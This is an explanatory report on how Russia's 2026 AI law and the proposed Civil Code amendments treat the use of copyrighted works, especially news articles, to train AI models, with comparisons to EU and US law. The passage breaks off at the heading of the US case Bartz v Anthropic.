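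Russian developers may be shorter of advanced chips and electricity than of text. According to bne IntelliNews, grey-market imports of servers with advanced chips fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and utilities in the Moscow region were refusing to connect new data centres. Free newspaper articles do not solve either problem, though they could leave developers with more money for hardware if any is available to buy.

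The exception also does little to reward independence. A company that trains from scratch gets the same free text as one that starts from Qwen, although the second still depends on Alibaba for new versions. To encourage fully Russian models, lawmakers could have limited the exception to those with sovereign status, perhaps with more generous rules on storage.

A stronger argument for Article 10 is legal certainty. Gaidar Institute researcher Kirill Chernovol thinks developers now have more of it, according to the institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026). That is true for a company with the required status that uses open web pages and deletes its copies. But large foundation models make up only about 17.2 percent of the global AI market, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in the same comment, so developers of most other AI products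 gain no certainty from the exception.

Limiting the exception to certain developers makes it narrower but may do little to help it meet the three-step test. A newspaper can lose readers to a Russian chatbot as easily as to an American one, so the developer's ownership has little bearing on the harm.

### Objections about competition

Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch and a prominent lobbyist for the Russian IT sector, wrote that the law would cement the monopoly of Sber and Yandex. Her company has its own interests, and part of her criticism concerned security. "Monopoly" is also inexact, since Sber and Yandex compete with each other. Her complaint that the law favours large companies is still plausible, because the costs of obtaining the required status weigh most on small firms. Before it can use the text, a start-up with ten engineers must find a suitable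 data centre and pass a government check, on the same terms as Sber but without Sber's legal department.

The Duma could have reduced this burden, but it rejected an amendment that would have given small and medium-sized businesses a simpler route to national status, and another that would have created state cloud platforms and data centres for training such models, according to РАПСИ. A shared data centre would have helped small developers pass the existing tests, so supporters of the law could argue more convincingly that the first amendment would weaken the checks than that the second would.

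The government can also require the use of sovereign or national models in cases it chooses, but needs the Bank of Russia's agreement to do so in finance. Interfax gives state information systems as an example. A status holder could then have free training data and customers barred from buying from its unlicensed or foreign competitors. The effect would come slowly, because systems already using other models on 1 March 2027 may continue until 1 September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia.

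Firm.One warns that these advantages, added to the high cost of entering the market, could lead the competition authority to treat status holders as dominant. Russian competition law allows companies to hold a dominant position but prohibits abusing it, for instance by refusing access to large datasets without justification or obstructing new entrants.

This remedy would be hard to reconcile with Article 10. Suppose the authority ordered a dominant developer to share its dataset with a start-up. If the dataset contained newspaper articles copied under the exception, the developer would be allowed only to make short-term copies to train its own qualifying model. Handing over the files would be a further use of the articles, and the start-up might not have qualifying status itself. Competition law could require the developer to share data that it owns or has licensed with a right to share,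 but it could not override the newspaper's rights.

The division between developers also affects the licensing market publishers wanted in May. From March, the companies that clearly need permission to train on open news pages will mostly be small Russian firms, which cannot pay much, and foreign ones, which may do their copying abroad. The large Russian developers that could afford a licence are the most likely to qualify for the exception. The main things publishers can still sell them are access to closed archives and the right to keep copies.

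## The August 2026 proposal to make developers pay

On 17 August, 22 days after President Putin signed the AI law, Ведомости reported that large technology companies might have to pay for training they had already done. A working group was drafting amendments to both the AI law and Part Four of the Civil Code. Its draft treated training as a use of protected works, let rights holders publicly forbid it and required a one-off payment for past training. If lawmakers had adopted the amendments before March 2027, developers might never have been able to use the free exception in Article 10.

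### Who drafted the amendments and why they came so soon

The Codification Council set up the working group in July, before Putin signed the AI law, and Pavel Krasheninnikov chaired it. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported on 19 July that the group was meant to bring Part Four into line with the law, starting with authors' rights. Krasheninnikov told the paper that Russia already had a huge law on "natural intelligence", meaning Part Four, and that natural and artificial intelligence were now colliding in public for the first time. He promised to look for a balance.

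BFM.ru described the result as a Duma proposal, probably because Krasheninnikov also chairs the Duma's legislation committee. In August it was still a working group's draft that nobody had introduced as a bill.

The president had also ordered officials, businesses and rights holders to resolve the contradictions between the AI law and the Code, with proposals due by the end of September, according to Sostav.ru. Lawmakers had another reason to hurry. Article 10 would take effect on 1 March 2027, and until then they could replace the free exception without taking anything away from companies that had begun to rely on it.

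The idea of paying authors predated the working group. The weekly Аргументы и факты reported that the state development corporation VEB.RF had proposed it by 26 June, a day after the bill reached the Duma. VEB.RF's Igor Drozdov later joined the group.

In early August the participants were still considering quite different mechanisms. Sostav.ru lists voluntary licences, collective management of rights and a version of Russia's "tax on blanks", and says they were also studying European rules and China's special platforms for licensing data. Some experts also wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training data.

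The "tax on blanks" is a levy on blank discs, memory cards and recording equipment. Article 1245 of the Code lets people copy music and films for personal use without permission, and the manufacturers and importers of these goods pay the levy in return. The government has set the rate at 1 percent of the goods' value. An accredited organisation collects the money and divides it among authors, performers and producers. The levy is cheap to run because nobody checks which songs a buyer copied, but it also falls on people who only store their own photographs.

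### Who would pay, and for what

| Question | August draft | Left open in published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Developers of AI models | Whether small firms, or firms that adapt a foreign model, pay less |
| For which works? | Works protected by copyright and material protected by related rights | What happens if nobody can find the owner |
| On what basis? | Training counts as a use | Whether the sum depends on the number of works, the developer's revenue or something else |
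| Who receives the money? | Rights holders | How to divide it among them |
| Who collects it? | No named body | Everything |
| At what rate? | No published rate | Everything |
| What about past training? | A one-off payment | How far back it goes, and whether it settles old claims |

The government would set the payment procedure, according to BFM.ru. This left most of the important decisions to the government. In any such scheme, a developer owes a rate multiplied by some base, and each rights holder receives a share of the total. Without knowing the rate, the base and the rule for dividing the money, neither Sber nor a regional newspaper could have worked out how the draft would affect its budget.

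What the fee is based on could matter as much as the rate. If developers paid one rouble per work, a company with 50 million articles in its dataset would owe 50 million roubles, whether or not its model made money. A percentage of revenue would be easier for a start-up to bear, but a company could owe very little if it gave its chatbot away to attract customers to its other services. A flat fee would be simple but would hurt small developers most.

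Lawmakers put more detail about the blank-media levy into the Code itself. They named the payers and fixed the split at 40 percent for authors, 30 percent for performers and 30 percent for producers, but left the rate and the list of goods to the government. A similar split for training would have given the Duma a say in who gets the money, though it would have been harder to write because the same dataset may contain news, novels, songs and photographs.

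Treating training as a use would have ruled out the argument by Yandex's lawyer Artem Nikiforov that a model only consumes information. It might also have helped publishers whose articles developers had already downloaded. Under the June bill, a developer could argue that a newspaper's ban came too late for an article downloaded two years earlier. If every training run is a separate use, the date of the download matters less, and a ban posted in March 2027 could apply to a run that starts in April.

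The published accounts describe payment for past training more clearly than any payment for future training. If training counted as a use of a work, with no exception, developers would need permission for every work and rights holders would have no reason to post bans. So the draft probably allowed some future training without permission. The developers' complaints about paying for each text, picture or song suggest that they expected to pay for such training.

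### Could a rights holder refuse or set a price?

Under a licensing system, a newspaper can refuse to license its archive to a developer, or ask for 10 million roubles and wait. If the law instead sets the payment by formula and gives owners no right to refuse, as in a plan under discussion in India, the newspaper has to accept whatever amount the formula produces.

The August draft gave rights holders the power to refuse future training but not to set the price of past training.

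| | Can the owner refuse? | Can the owner set the price? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Yes | Yes, by negotiation |
| Payment fixed by law, no opt-out | No | No |
| August draft, future training | Yes, by a public ban | Only by banning training first and then selling a licence |
| August draft, past training | No, it has already happened | No, the government sets the procedure |

Suppose the newspaper with the merger article posts a ban on the day the amendments take effect. A developer building a new model would then have to leave the article out or negotiate. For a model the developer trained in 2025, the newspaper would get a share of the one-off payment and could not negotiate for more.

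A public ban would probably have been more useful than the technical restriction in Article 10, because it can apply to a work wherever a developer finds it, including on thirty sites that reposted it, whereas a tag protects only one web page. A novelist whose book exists only in print could also use a ban. But the developer would have to match each notice to the copies in its dataset, which is easy for an exact repost and harder for an edited one.

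A publisher that banned training would also give up any payment fixed by law and have to find a buyer. A developer that could use a thousand other newspapers at the official rate would not pay much more for one that had opted out, unless that paper had something the others lacked. Kommersant might get a higher price for its business reporting. A small-town paper would probably do better to take the fixed payment, however low the government set it.

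### The AI Alliance's letter

The developers replied on 27 August, ten days after the first report, when the AI Alliance wrote to Krasheninnikov as chair of the Duma committee. The business news agency Prime also lists the oil company Gazprom Neft among the Alliance's members.

The Alliance asked lawmakers to add a rule like Article 10(2) to the Civil Code. The rule would cover lawfully acquired and openly available works, with the same opt-out by technical means. This answered the Council's objection that only the Code may limit exclusive rights, and it would let lawmakers keep training free.

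Copying Article 10(2) word for word would have given developers permission only for short-term recording, so the lawfulness of datasets kept for years would have remained in doubt. Neither Prime nor Вести mentions the limit to sovereign and national models in its account of the request. If the Alliance meant to drop that limit, a bank training a small model for its own chatbot could also have used the exception.

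Sostav.ru gives two reasons for the letter. New restrictions and financial obligations could make Russian AI services less competitive, and a system of paying for each work would be almost impossible to run, because developers often cannot identify a work's owner or tell how much the work contributed to a model. The Alliance also opposed compulsory labelling of everything made with AI and suggested voluntary labels for works made by people.

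The accounts of the letter contain no figures for the extra cost of training or the effect on prices and market share, which weakens the argument about competitiveness. The Alliance could not calculate the cost of a payment whose rate nobody had set, but its members could have published what they now spend on text or estimated the rate at which they would abandon a project. Payment would certainly raise costs, but without such figures it is hard to judge whether Russian developers could afford it.

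The practical objection is better, but it mainly counts against paying for each work according to its influence on the model. Many payment schemes don't need that kind of measurement. Radio stations pay for the songs they play, and manufacturers of memory cards pay without knowing what anyone will record. Developers could pay into a common fund, to be divided among publishers according to the size of their archives. Some publishers would then get money for articles that no developer used, while others would get too little.

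In September another industry group, the IT association APKIT, warned that compulsory payments for openly available content could become a levy on AI technology itself, Ведомости reported. Whether the warning is fair depends on how the payments are calculated. A developer that trains only on its own documents and out-of-copyright books should owe nothing under a charge for using protected works. It would still have to pay if every developer were charged a percentage of revenue, much as the owner of the holiday photographs has to pay the blank-media levy. The warning is therefore a good reason to base payments on use, but the developers had just said that they could not track use.

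### The music industry's answer

Music industry representatives replied that putting a work online does not mean agreeing to its commercial use. They also said that the Alliance's model would make authors responsible for protecting their own works from training, according to Sostav.ru.

The statement about consent is correct under Article 1229 of the Code, under which silence does not count as permission. But it doesn't fully answer the letter, because the Alliance was asking lawmakers to change that rule. Every copyright exception allows uses the owner has not agreed to, and newspapers rely on one when they quote a novel in a review.

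The complaint about responsibility is harder for developers to dismiss, because songwriters do not control streaming services' settings. The companies in the Alliance have engineers who could check a central list before each training run, so it would make more sense to give them the task, provided that somebody builds the list.

Experts suggested compromises, including a single register of bans and permissions, machine-readable marks and a central compensation system. A register would probably help most, because authors could use it without having a website and developers would have only one place to check. Somebody would have to verify that the person registering a ban owns the work. Otherwise a rival could block a newspaper's articles, or a scammer could claim the newspaper's compensation.

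### The argument over paying for past training

The one-off payment met the strongest resistance. Krasheninnikov's group wanted developers to pay for training they had done before the amendments took effect. According to Kommersant, the AI Alliance and the Big Data Association objected that nobody could reconstruct the old datasets and that the charge threatened the competitiveness of Russian models. The Council dropped the payment in November.

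#### Fairness to authors

Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, ask whether the people whose work trained AI systems will share in the value those systems create. Their paper covers American law, but two of its examples fit the Russian dispute: artists who may be unable to sell new work once cheap substitutes exist, and news publishers whose reporting AI can paraphrase. A rule that starts in March 2027 does little for either group if the models competing with them were trained in 2025.

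Charging only for future training could also be unfair to new developers. A company that copied the whole Russian web in 2024 would keep a model trained on that content for free, while a newcomer in 2027 would have to pay for the same articles. A one-off payment for past training would reduce the established company's advantage.

But it could be unfair in another way. T-Bank built T-Pro 2.0 on Alibaba's Qwen, and Alibaba did most of the training. Sber trained GigaChat itself. If each company paid only for its own training, Sber would probably owe far more than T-Bank for a comparable product, and Alibaba might pay nothing. The state would then be penalising the independent development that the AI law is supposed to encourage. Charging for the whole model, including the borrowed parts, would avoid this, but then a Russian company would have to pay for copies that someone else made abroad.

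Journalists might not have seen much of the money either, unless the government's procedure reserved a share for them.

#### Legal certainty

A developer could not have budgeted in 2023 for a charge that officials proposed in 2026. Lawyers warned of unpredictable financial risks, according to Sostav.ru. The Civil Code doesn't absolutely forbid such a charge. Article 4 allows lawmakers to expressly apply a law to earlier events, but they need a good reason.

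The strength of the objection depends on whether the earlier training was lawful. If it was, the payment would have been a new charge for something developers had already done legally, and they would have had a serious grievance. If copying articles into a dataset already infringed copyright, which is the better reading of the old rules, developers owed compensation before anyone proposed the amendments. They would then have had little reason to call the payment a surprise, since the alternative was a lawsuit with a separate claim for each article.

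A one-off payment might even have given developers more legal certainty. Lawmakers could have protected any developer that paid from claims over earlier training. Sber or Yandex would then have paid a known sum instead of facing a risk of unknown size, and authors would have received something without having to prove a case. The published accounts mention no such protection. Without it, a company could have paid the price set by the government and later been sued by a publisher over the same dataset. The drafters would have had a much better case if they had presented the payment as a settlement.

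#### Proving what developers used

Kommersant explains that developers do not always have complete records of what went into a model, and that without those records nobody can calculate the payments or identify everyone who should receive them. This is plausible, since a company may have combined its own crawl with several ready-made archives, removed duplicates, deleted the intermediate files and lost the employees who remembered how it was done.

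Californian lawmakers have faced a similar argument. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analyses a bill that would make developers of generative AI document the protected material they train on and help owners find out whether their works were used. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposes the bill, calls compliance practically impossible in a June 2026 post on Techdirt's *ai training* page. He points out that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works, and that ownership information online is often missing or impossible to verify. Developers in Russia would have even less to search, because authors there do not need to register an article or a song to own the copyright.

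But a developer can record where a text came from without knowing who owns it. If a company kept its dataset, it can search the files for a newspaper's web address or for sentences from the merger article. If the files are stored as tokens, it can turn them back into text first. If the company used a public web archive, the archive's index lists the pages it contains. These methods would miss some works, especially reposts without a source, but a list covering most of a large publisher's articles would be enough to start paying that publisher.

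The companies' argument that nobody can establish what a model was trained on is also hard to reconcile with seeking sovereign status, which requires reproducible training. Sber would face this difficulty if it applied for that status for GigaChat. The argument is more credible from companies that built on Qwen, since they never had Alibaba's dataset.

Excusing every company without records would also leave developers that kept careful files paying a charge that others avoided by deleting theirs. Lawmakers could instead estimate the payment for companies that cannot document their training, perhaps from the size of the model or the revenue it earns. This would settle how to charge the developer but not how to divide the money. A regional newspaper and a national one would still argue over how much of an undocumented dataset came from each, and any answer would be partly a guess.

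## The Codification Council's amendments of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, the Codification Council considered a draft that leaves out payment for past training and gives developers three ways to use protected works from 1 March 2027. They could sign a contract, rely on an open licence, or use a work without permission and pay for it. Rights holders could block this last use of their works by posting a notice on the website of the organisation that collects the payments.

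### How much the Council's approval counts

President Boris Yeltsin set up the Council in 1999 to advise on civil legislation. Its approval does not bind the State Duma. The Council also cannot introduce bills, a right the Constitution reserves for a fixed list that includes the president, the government and individual deputies.

Usually a ministry writes a bill and asks the Council for its opinion. On 23 April 2026, for instance, the Council adopted an expert opinion on changes to Parts One and Two of the Civil Code that the Ministry of Economic Development had sent in a letter dated 6 April.

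The Council's own working group wrote the AI amendments, and Krasheninnikov chaired both the group and the November meeting. Because the Council was judging its own work, its approval is weak evidence that the text is well drafted. It is better evidence of the text's chances of becoming law, since Krasheninnikov also heads the Duma committee on legislation, and deputy ministers of culture and digital development sat in the group. Even so, the Duma passed the AI law in July with a training rule outside the Code, after the Council had criticised the first draft.

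The work seems to have run a little late. Putin wanted proposals by the end of September, but on 4 October Antipov was still reporting that the group wanted to tie the Code to generative models.

### Why the Council wants the rule in the Code

The Council's press service repeated Mikheeva's objection that only the Code can limit exclusive rights, as Парламентская газета reported. The press service also cited the Constitution, which guarantees the protection of intellectual property.

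The constitutional reason is the weaker one, because the Constitution leaves it to the law to protect intellectual property, and the law has always included exceptions, such as quotation.

The argument from the Code is better, but it does not void Article 10 of the AI law. The Constitutional Court held in 1999 that no federal law outranks another, but in 2004 it accepted that lawmakers may give a code priority within its field. In a lawsuit over training, the developer would cite the 1999 ruling and the newspaper would cite the 2004 one.

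Moving the training rule into the Code would end that argument whether training was free or paid. The AI Alliance had asked in August for a free version in the Code. The Council's legal objection therefore explains why it wanted to amend the Code, but not why it chose to make developers pay for training data.

### The three routes

Under the draft, digitising, storing or processing a work counts as using it, whether the purpose is to train a neural network or to run one. A developer would have to take one of the three routes for each step.

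| | Contract | Open licence | Use without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees to the use? | The rights holder and one developer | The rights holder, publicly and for everyone | Nobody |
| What does the developer pay? | Whatever the two sides negotiate | Nothing, according to Kommersant and Sostav.ru | Compensation, under a procedure the government sets |
| Who collects the money? | The rights holder | Nobody | An accredited collecting society |
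| How does the rights holder refuse? | By not signing | By not publishing a licence | By posting a notice on the society's website |

The contract is the licence that publishers asked for in May. They can already sign one, so the main change is to their bargaining position. A developer that now hopes to train for free from March would have to compare the newspaper's price with the official rate or, if the newspaper had posted a notice, do without its articles.

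Kommersant describes the open licence as free use with the author's open consent. The Code has had a general rule on open licences, Article 1286.1, since 2014. Such a licence is free unless it states otherwise, so a newspaper could perhaps publish one with a price. If the licence sets no time limit, the contract for an article runs for five years. A university press office that wants chatbots to be able to describe its research might gladly accept these terms, but a newspaper would have less reason to, except for promotional material.

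The main novelty is the route that doesn't require permission. Article 1244 of the Code lets an accredited society collect payment for owners who never joined it, as the music societies do, so a developer would no longer have to trace every owner. The society would have to find the owners or decide what to do with their money.

No existing society is an obvious choice for newspapers. The Code allows societies to be accredited in six fields, which cover various uses of music, the resale of art and the levy on blank media. Lawmakers would have to add a field for AI or extend an existing one. They would also have to decide whether one society should represent novelists, photographers, record companies and the press, even though these groups would compete for the same money.

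The wording on running a network could matter to newspapers as much as the wording on training, because it would apparently cover assistants that fetch and summarise news, which Article 10 does not. An AI service might then be able to summarise any newspaper's articles by paying the society, without negotiating with the newspaper. Dzen would have less reason to keep making monthly payments to media outlets for AI digests if the official rate were lower.

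A newspaper could prevent this by posting a notice, but it might want to forbid training while still letting assistants summarise its articles and send it readers. The published accounts do not mention separate notices for the two uses.

The Code already lets individuals copy works for personal purposes, and the draft would extend this permission to working with AI programs and models. For example, a reader could paste the merger article into a chatbot and ask what it means for bank fees. The rule might even help a hobbyist who adapts an open model at home, whom the AI law leaves out. It is less clear whether the rule would protect the company running the chatbot, which processes the pasted article on its own servers for profit.

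The amendments would also require labels on material made with generative networks; the AI Alliance had opposed mandatory labelling in August. A person would have rights in that material only if they had made a creative contribution to it.

### Whether sovereign and national models keep their advantage

The free use in Article 10 would probably disappear. Every route in the draft requires either the rights holder's agreement or a payment, and none of the published accounts mentions an exemption for sovereign or national models. If Sber obtained sovereign status for GigaChat, it would still have to pay for newspaper articles used without permission.

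Developers of sovereign and national models could keep a smaller advantage if the paid route were open only to them. Everyone else would then need a contract or an open licence. The accounts do not make clear whether the route is limited in this way, which would matter a great deal to small companies.

| Developer copying articles in Russia | Article 10 of the AI law | Draft, if the paid route is open to everyone | Draft, if the paid route requires a status |
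|---|---|---|---|
| Sber, with a sovereign model | Free | Official rate | Official rate |
| Bank training a small model for its own chatbot | Needs a licence | Official rate | Needs a licence |
| Foreign company | Needs a licence | Official rate | Needs a licence |

The open version is more likely, because the press service referred to AI developers in general and Krasheninnikov said that "the IT industry" would get legal access to data. The open version would also reverse the AI law's effect on competition, since a small start-up could use the same articles on the same terms as Sber without first passing a government check.

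This would weaken the incentive to seek either status without removing it, since the government could still require state bodies to use such models.

### The removal of payment for past training

On 17 November Vedomosti reported that rights holders would not receive payments for past training. Its sources included the Ministry of Digital Development, according to Kommersant. According to Sostav.ru, this was because the law would not apply to earlier events and nobody could reliably work out who was owed what, as the developers had argued.

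The first reason mostly restates the decision, since lawmakers could have made the rule retroactive. The second is a serious practical problem, but it will continue after March 2027. If a developer keeps no record of what it trains on next summer, the society will know no more about that dataset than about one from 2024. Developers can keep records from now on, and the draft would be much stronger if it required them to, but the published accounts describe no such requirement.

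Rights holders kept their older claims. If a developer broke the rules in force when it copied the merger article, the newspaper can still sue for compensation under those rules. The Council removed a payment that would have reached many authors without a lawsuit, and left them a claim that only a well-resourced publisher is likely to pursue. Developers avoided a new charge but can still be sued over old copying, so they gained less than the headlines suggested.

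Old datasets could also create new liability. Suppose a developer downloaded a newspaper's archive in 2024 and still has it on disk on 1 March 2027. The draft counts storage for training as a use, so on a literal reading, the developer would need a legal basis for keeping the archive from that day on. If the newspaper had posted a notice, the developer would have to delete the files or sign a contract. This reasoning would be harder to apply to a finished model, unless the model had memorised the articles.

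### One newspaper under the proposed rules

Suppose the newspaper that published the merger article has 200,000 articles online. Its staff wrote 150,000 of them, freelancers wrote 20,000, and news agencies supplied 30,000.

#### What it could forbid

The newspaper could post a notice covering the 150,000 staff articles. Парламентская газета writes that "authors" could forbid the use of their works, while Kommersant and Sostav.ru refer to rights holders. "Rights holders" makes more sense. If the right belonged to authors personally, a reporter could withdraw an article that the newspaper wanted to sell, or leave available one that it wanted to withdraw.

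Whether the newspaper could withdraw the freelance articles depends on each contract. It could not withdraw the agencies' articles or bare news, so a developer that respected the newspaper's notice could still use a good part of the website.

The notice would avoid the technical work and the doubts about meta-tags that came with the opt-out Grigorenko's office described to Rossiyskaya Gazeta in July. But someone must still decide how precise the notice has to be. A newspaper could easily write "everything we have published since 1995", but a developer would struggle to match that to copies on other sites. A list of 150,000 titles would be easier to match, but the newspaper would have to add to it every day.

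The society would also have a conflict of interest. Collecting societies normally keep part of what they collect to cover their costs, so every notice could reduce the society's own funding. It would have little reason to make the notice page easy to find. A separate body, perhaps the ministry, could run the register instead.

#### What it could charge for

If the newspaper did nothing, developers could use its articles and the society would owe it a share of the payments. The government has not set a rate. If the share were 10 roubles a year for each staff article, the total would be 1.5 million roubles a year. Five developers contributing equally would each pay 300,000 roubles a year for the newspaper's archive.

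Suppose one of them offers 1 million roubles for a contract that includes clean files and tomorrow's articles. If the newspaper had to post a notice against everyone to get that price, it would gain 1 million and lose 1.5 million. If it could sign the contract and stay in the scheme for the other four, it would earn 2.2 million.

| Newspaper's choice | From the contract | From the society | Total per year |
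|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Posts a notice and signs one contract | 1 million | 0 | 1 million |
| Signs one contract without posting a notice | 1 million | 1.2 million | 2.2 million |

The last option depends on a developer paying 1 million for something it could largely get for 300,000. A developer might do so if it wanted the files quickly or needed articles from behind the paywall. For ordinary open pages, the official rate would cap most negotiated prices, and only a notice would remove the cap. The government's choice of rate would therefore affect the licensing market as well as the payments from the society.

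#### What it would have to prove

To receive its share, the newspaper would first have to show which articles it owns. It would need to check old freelance contracts, some of which it may no longer have. The government's procedure would determine whether it also has to show that developers used the articles. Ownership is enough if the society divides the money by archive size, but if the society pays for actual use, developers will have to report what they trained on.

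If a developer ignored the notice, the newspaper would have to prove that the developer copied, stored or processed its article after the date of the notice. The date would be easy to establish from the society's website, but the newspaper's server logs would often not provide evidence of the use. Krasheninnikov called the right to forbid training "unconditional". That is true in that the newspaper needs no reason to refuse, but it could enforce its refusal only if it could prove a breach.

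### Reactions in late November

The dispute continued after the draft. On 26 November Ведомости reported that rights holders were demanding payment for training on their works and that developers were warning of higher costs and restricted access to data.

The draft would give rights holders much of what they wanted, at least for the future. They still had reason to keep pressing, because until the draft becomes law, the rule due to start in March is the one that allows free AI training.

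Neither side appears to have published an estimate of the payments' cost, so the developers' cost warning is still as hard to assess as when BFM.ru reported it in August.

The state could also cover some of the cost. Ведомости reported that the authorities might increase the budget of the federal AI project by 60 percent, on the same day it reported the removal of past payments. If the government wants cheap domestic models, it could use such money to help developers pay for text, and the public would bear the expense instead of authors. There is no sign so far that it plans to do this.

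The draft restricts access to data more than Article 10 does, because developers of qualifying models would pay for articles and could lose some of them to notices. But it gives developers more access than the Code's general rules do, because they could copy a newspaper's articles and keep them for years without asking, as long as they paid and found no notice. Even Sber might prefer a paid right to keep its dataset over a free right limited to short-term recording.

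Notices would probably remove a small share of a developer's training text but a larger share of its value. If Russian news made up 2 percent of a developer's dataset and the owners of half of it posted notices, the developer would lose 1 percent of its text. That 1 percent might include most of the original reporting on Russian companies and courts, since the publishers with the strongest archives have the best chance of selling licences.

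### The position in December 2026

The Council's draft was due to go to the State Duma, but as of early December nobody appears to have introduced it, and no sponsor has been publicly named. Krasheninnikov is the obvious candidate because he can introduce a bill as a deputy and his committee would normally handle it. The government or the president could also introduce it, which would show more clearly that the ministries agree on the text.

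The bill would then have to pass three readings in the Duma, be approved by the Federation Council and be signed by Putin. There is enough time for this if the authorities want it to happen. The AI law took 31 days from introduction to signature, and there are 86 days between 5 December and 1 March, though they include the New Year holidays.

Lawmakers would need a separate bill to repeal or rewrite Article 10 of the AI law, because Article 3 of the Civil Code forbids them to combine changes to the Code with changes to other laws. If they passed only the Code amendments, two contradictory rules would be in force. A developer with a national model would rely on Article 10, while a newspaper would rely on the Code.

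If the Duma misses the March date, the rule allowing free training will take effect before any payment rule. Developers that expect to pay later would have a good reason to collect and train on as many articles as they could in the meantime. The Council has already abandoned the idea of charging for past training.

Besides meeting the date, the paid route would need a payment procedure set by the government and an accredited society with a working website. Until that website exists, newspapers can't post their notices and developers have nobody to pay. Lawmakers could delay the paid route until the society is ready, in which case developers would need licences in the meantime. They could also let developers use works immediately and pay later, but newspapers would then need another way to refuse.

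## How the EU, the United States, Japan, India and France treat the same question

In early August, the people drafting the Russian rules were studying European rules and China's platforms for licensing data, according to Sostav.ru. Kommersant said its May interview with Alexander Zhuravlev covered the experience of the EU, China and the United States. Zhuravlev said that Russia might need a legal framework comparable to other countries' to develop its own technology, and could draw on their experience.

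The AI law's wording appears to come from EU law and perhaps from Japan's. Article 10 refers to "patterns, trends and correlations", the phrase the EU's 2019 copyright directive uses to define text and data mining. It also lists extracting, comparing and classifying in the same order as Japan's exception for data analysis, although neither of those accounts mentions Japan. The EU and Japanese rules that contain this wording differ from Russia's in important ways.

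### The European Union: a free exception with an opt-out

Article 4 of EU Directive 2019/790 requires member states to let anyone, including companies, copy "lawfully accessible" works for text and data mining. Developers need no permission and owe no payment. The exception does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material online. Article 3 gives research organisations and cultural institutions a separate exception for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of that one.

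Article 4 is more permissive than Russia's Article 10 because it covers every developer and lets them keep copies for as long as the mining requires. A company could therefore store the merger article for the months it takes to train a model, though it might have to justify keeping it to train the next model.

The European opt-out is also better for publishers. A newspaper only has to express its refusal properly, so a meta-tag is more likely to count as a valid refusal there than under Article 10. For works that are not online, the directive's preamble allows refusal by contract or unilateral declaration, so a novelist whose book exists only in print can refuse.

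Disputes continue over the form a refusal must take. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled against a photographer who had sued the image-dataset organisation LAION. A picture agency's website had banned automated collection in ordinary English, but the court did not think software could have read that ban reliably in 2021. A court might well decide differently about a crawl in 2026, since language models now read such sentences easily.

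The EU's AI Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. Maurel (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, a report to the French National Assembly, explains that developers only have to list the top 10 percent of the web domains they collected from, ranked by the amount of content. Small companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that scraped 2 million domains could leave out 1.8 million, probably including most small-town newspapers. Russia's AI law does not require even this limited disclosure.

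According to the Act's preamble, the duty to respect opt-outs applies to any company placing a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. This is one answer to Anton Tkachev's worry that foreign developers would ignore strict Russian rules. But the EU can offer companies a much larger market in return for compliance, and a preamble does not create binding duties by itself.

#### Like Company v Google

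The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, is now considering its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian web portals, sued Google in Budapest. It alleged that Google had trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and had repeated them in chatbot answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice two questions about training and two about the answers.

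On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended that they decline to answer the questions about AI training. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), there was no evidence that Google had trained on these articles. EU law also gives press publishers a special right, but it covers only "online use", which in Szpunar's view does not include training.

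Szpunar (2026) concludes in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that training involves reproducing works, but that Article 4 generally permits it and the three-step test does not call for a different interpretation. This contradicts Artem Nikiforov's argument that training is not a use at all. His view is closer to that of Vorozhevich, who thinks developers do reproduce works but wants the law to let them do it for free.

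The opinion gives Russian developers only limited support. Szpunar warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional, and the judges do not have to follow him. He also assessed an exception with a broader opt-out than Russia's, which makes it easier to argue that the exception respects authors' interests. Maurel quotes a French law professor, Alexandra Bensamoun, who doubts that copying on this scale can be a "special case" and thinks a free exception competes with the potential market for licences.

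Szpunar was less favourable to Google on chatbot answers. He proposes two considerations for deciding whether an answer infringes the publisher's right of reproduction:

- whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall;
- whether the answer only reports facts or recognisably reuses the article's expression, so that the reader no longer needs to open the original.

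A chatbot could therefore say that two banks had merged and would have 12 million customers. An answer that followed the newspaper's account of the negotiations almost sentence by sentence would be harder to defend. Google would be responsible for infringing answers if they were inherent in its business model or it had not taken credible and effective measures against them.

Maurel expected a judgment in early 2027, around the time Russia's training exception takes effect. Even if the judges accept Szpunar's view of training, they may not settle how the law treats a model that memorises its training texts. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, and that the mining exception did not cover those copies.

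Some independent experts do not want the court to protect publishers more strongly. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals supply AI as a service, and that this might not solve the problems of authors' consent and how the money is distributed. Russian developers make a similar point about competitiveness, but unlike the Society's scholars, they have a financial interest in avoiding licence fees.

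### The United States: courts decide after the training

US law has no specific exception for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence in Section 107 of the Copyright Act. A judge weighs these factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the work a new purpose;
2. the nature of the work;
3. how much of the work the defendant took;
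4. the effect on the market for the work.

A developer usually finds out whether its training was lawful only after it has paid for it. This flexible approach helps when a new technology appears, but it offers much less certainty than Article 4 or even Russia's Article 10.

#### Bartz v Anthropic

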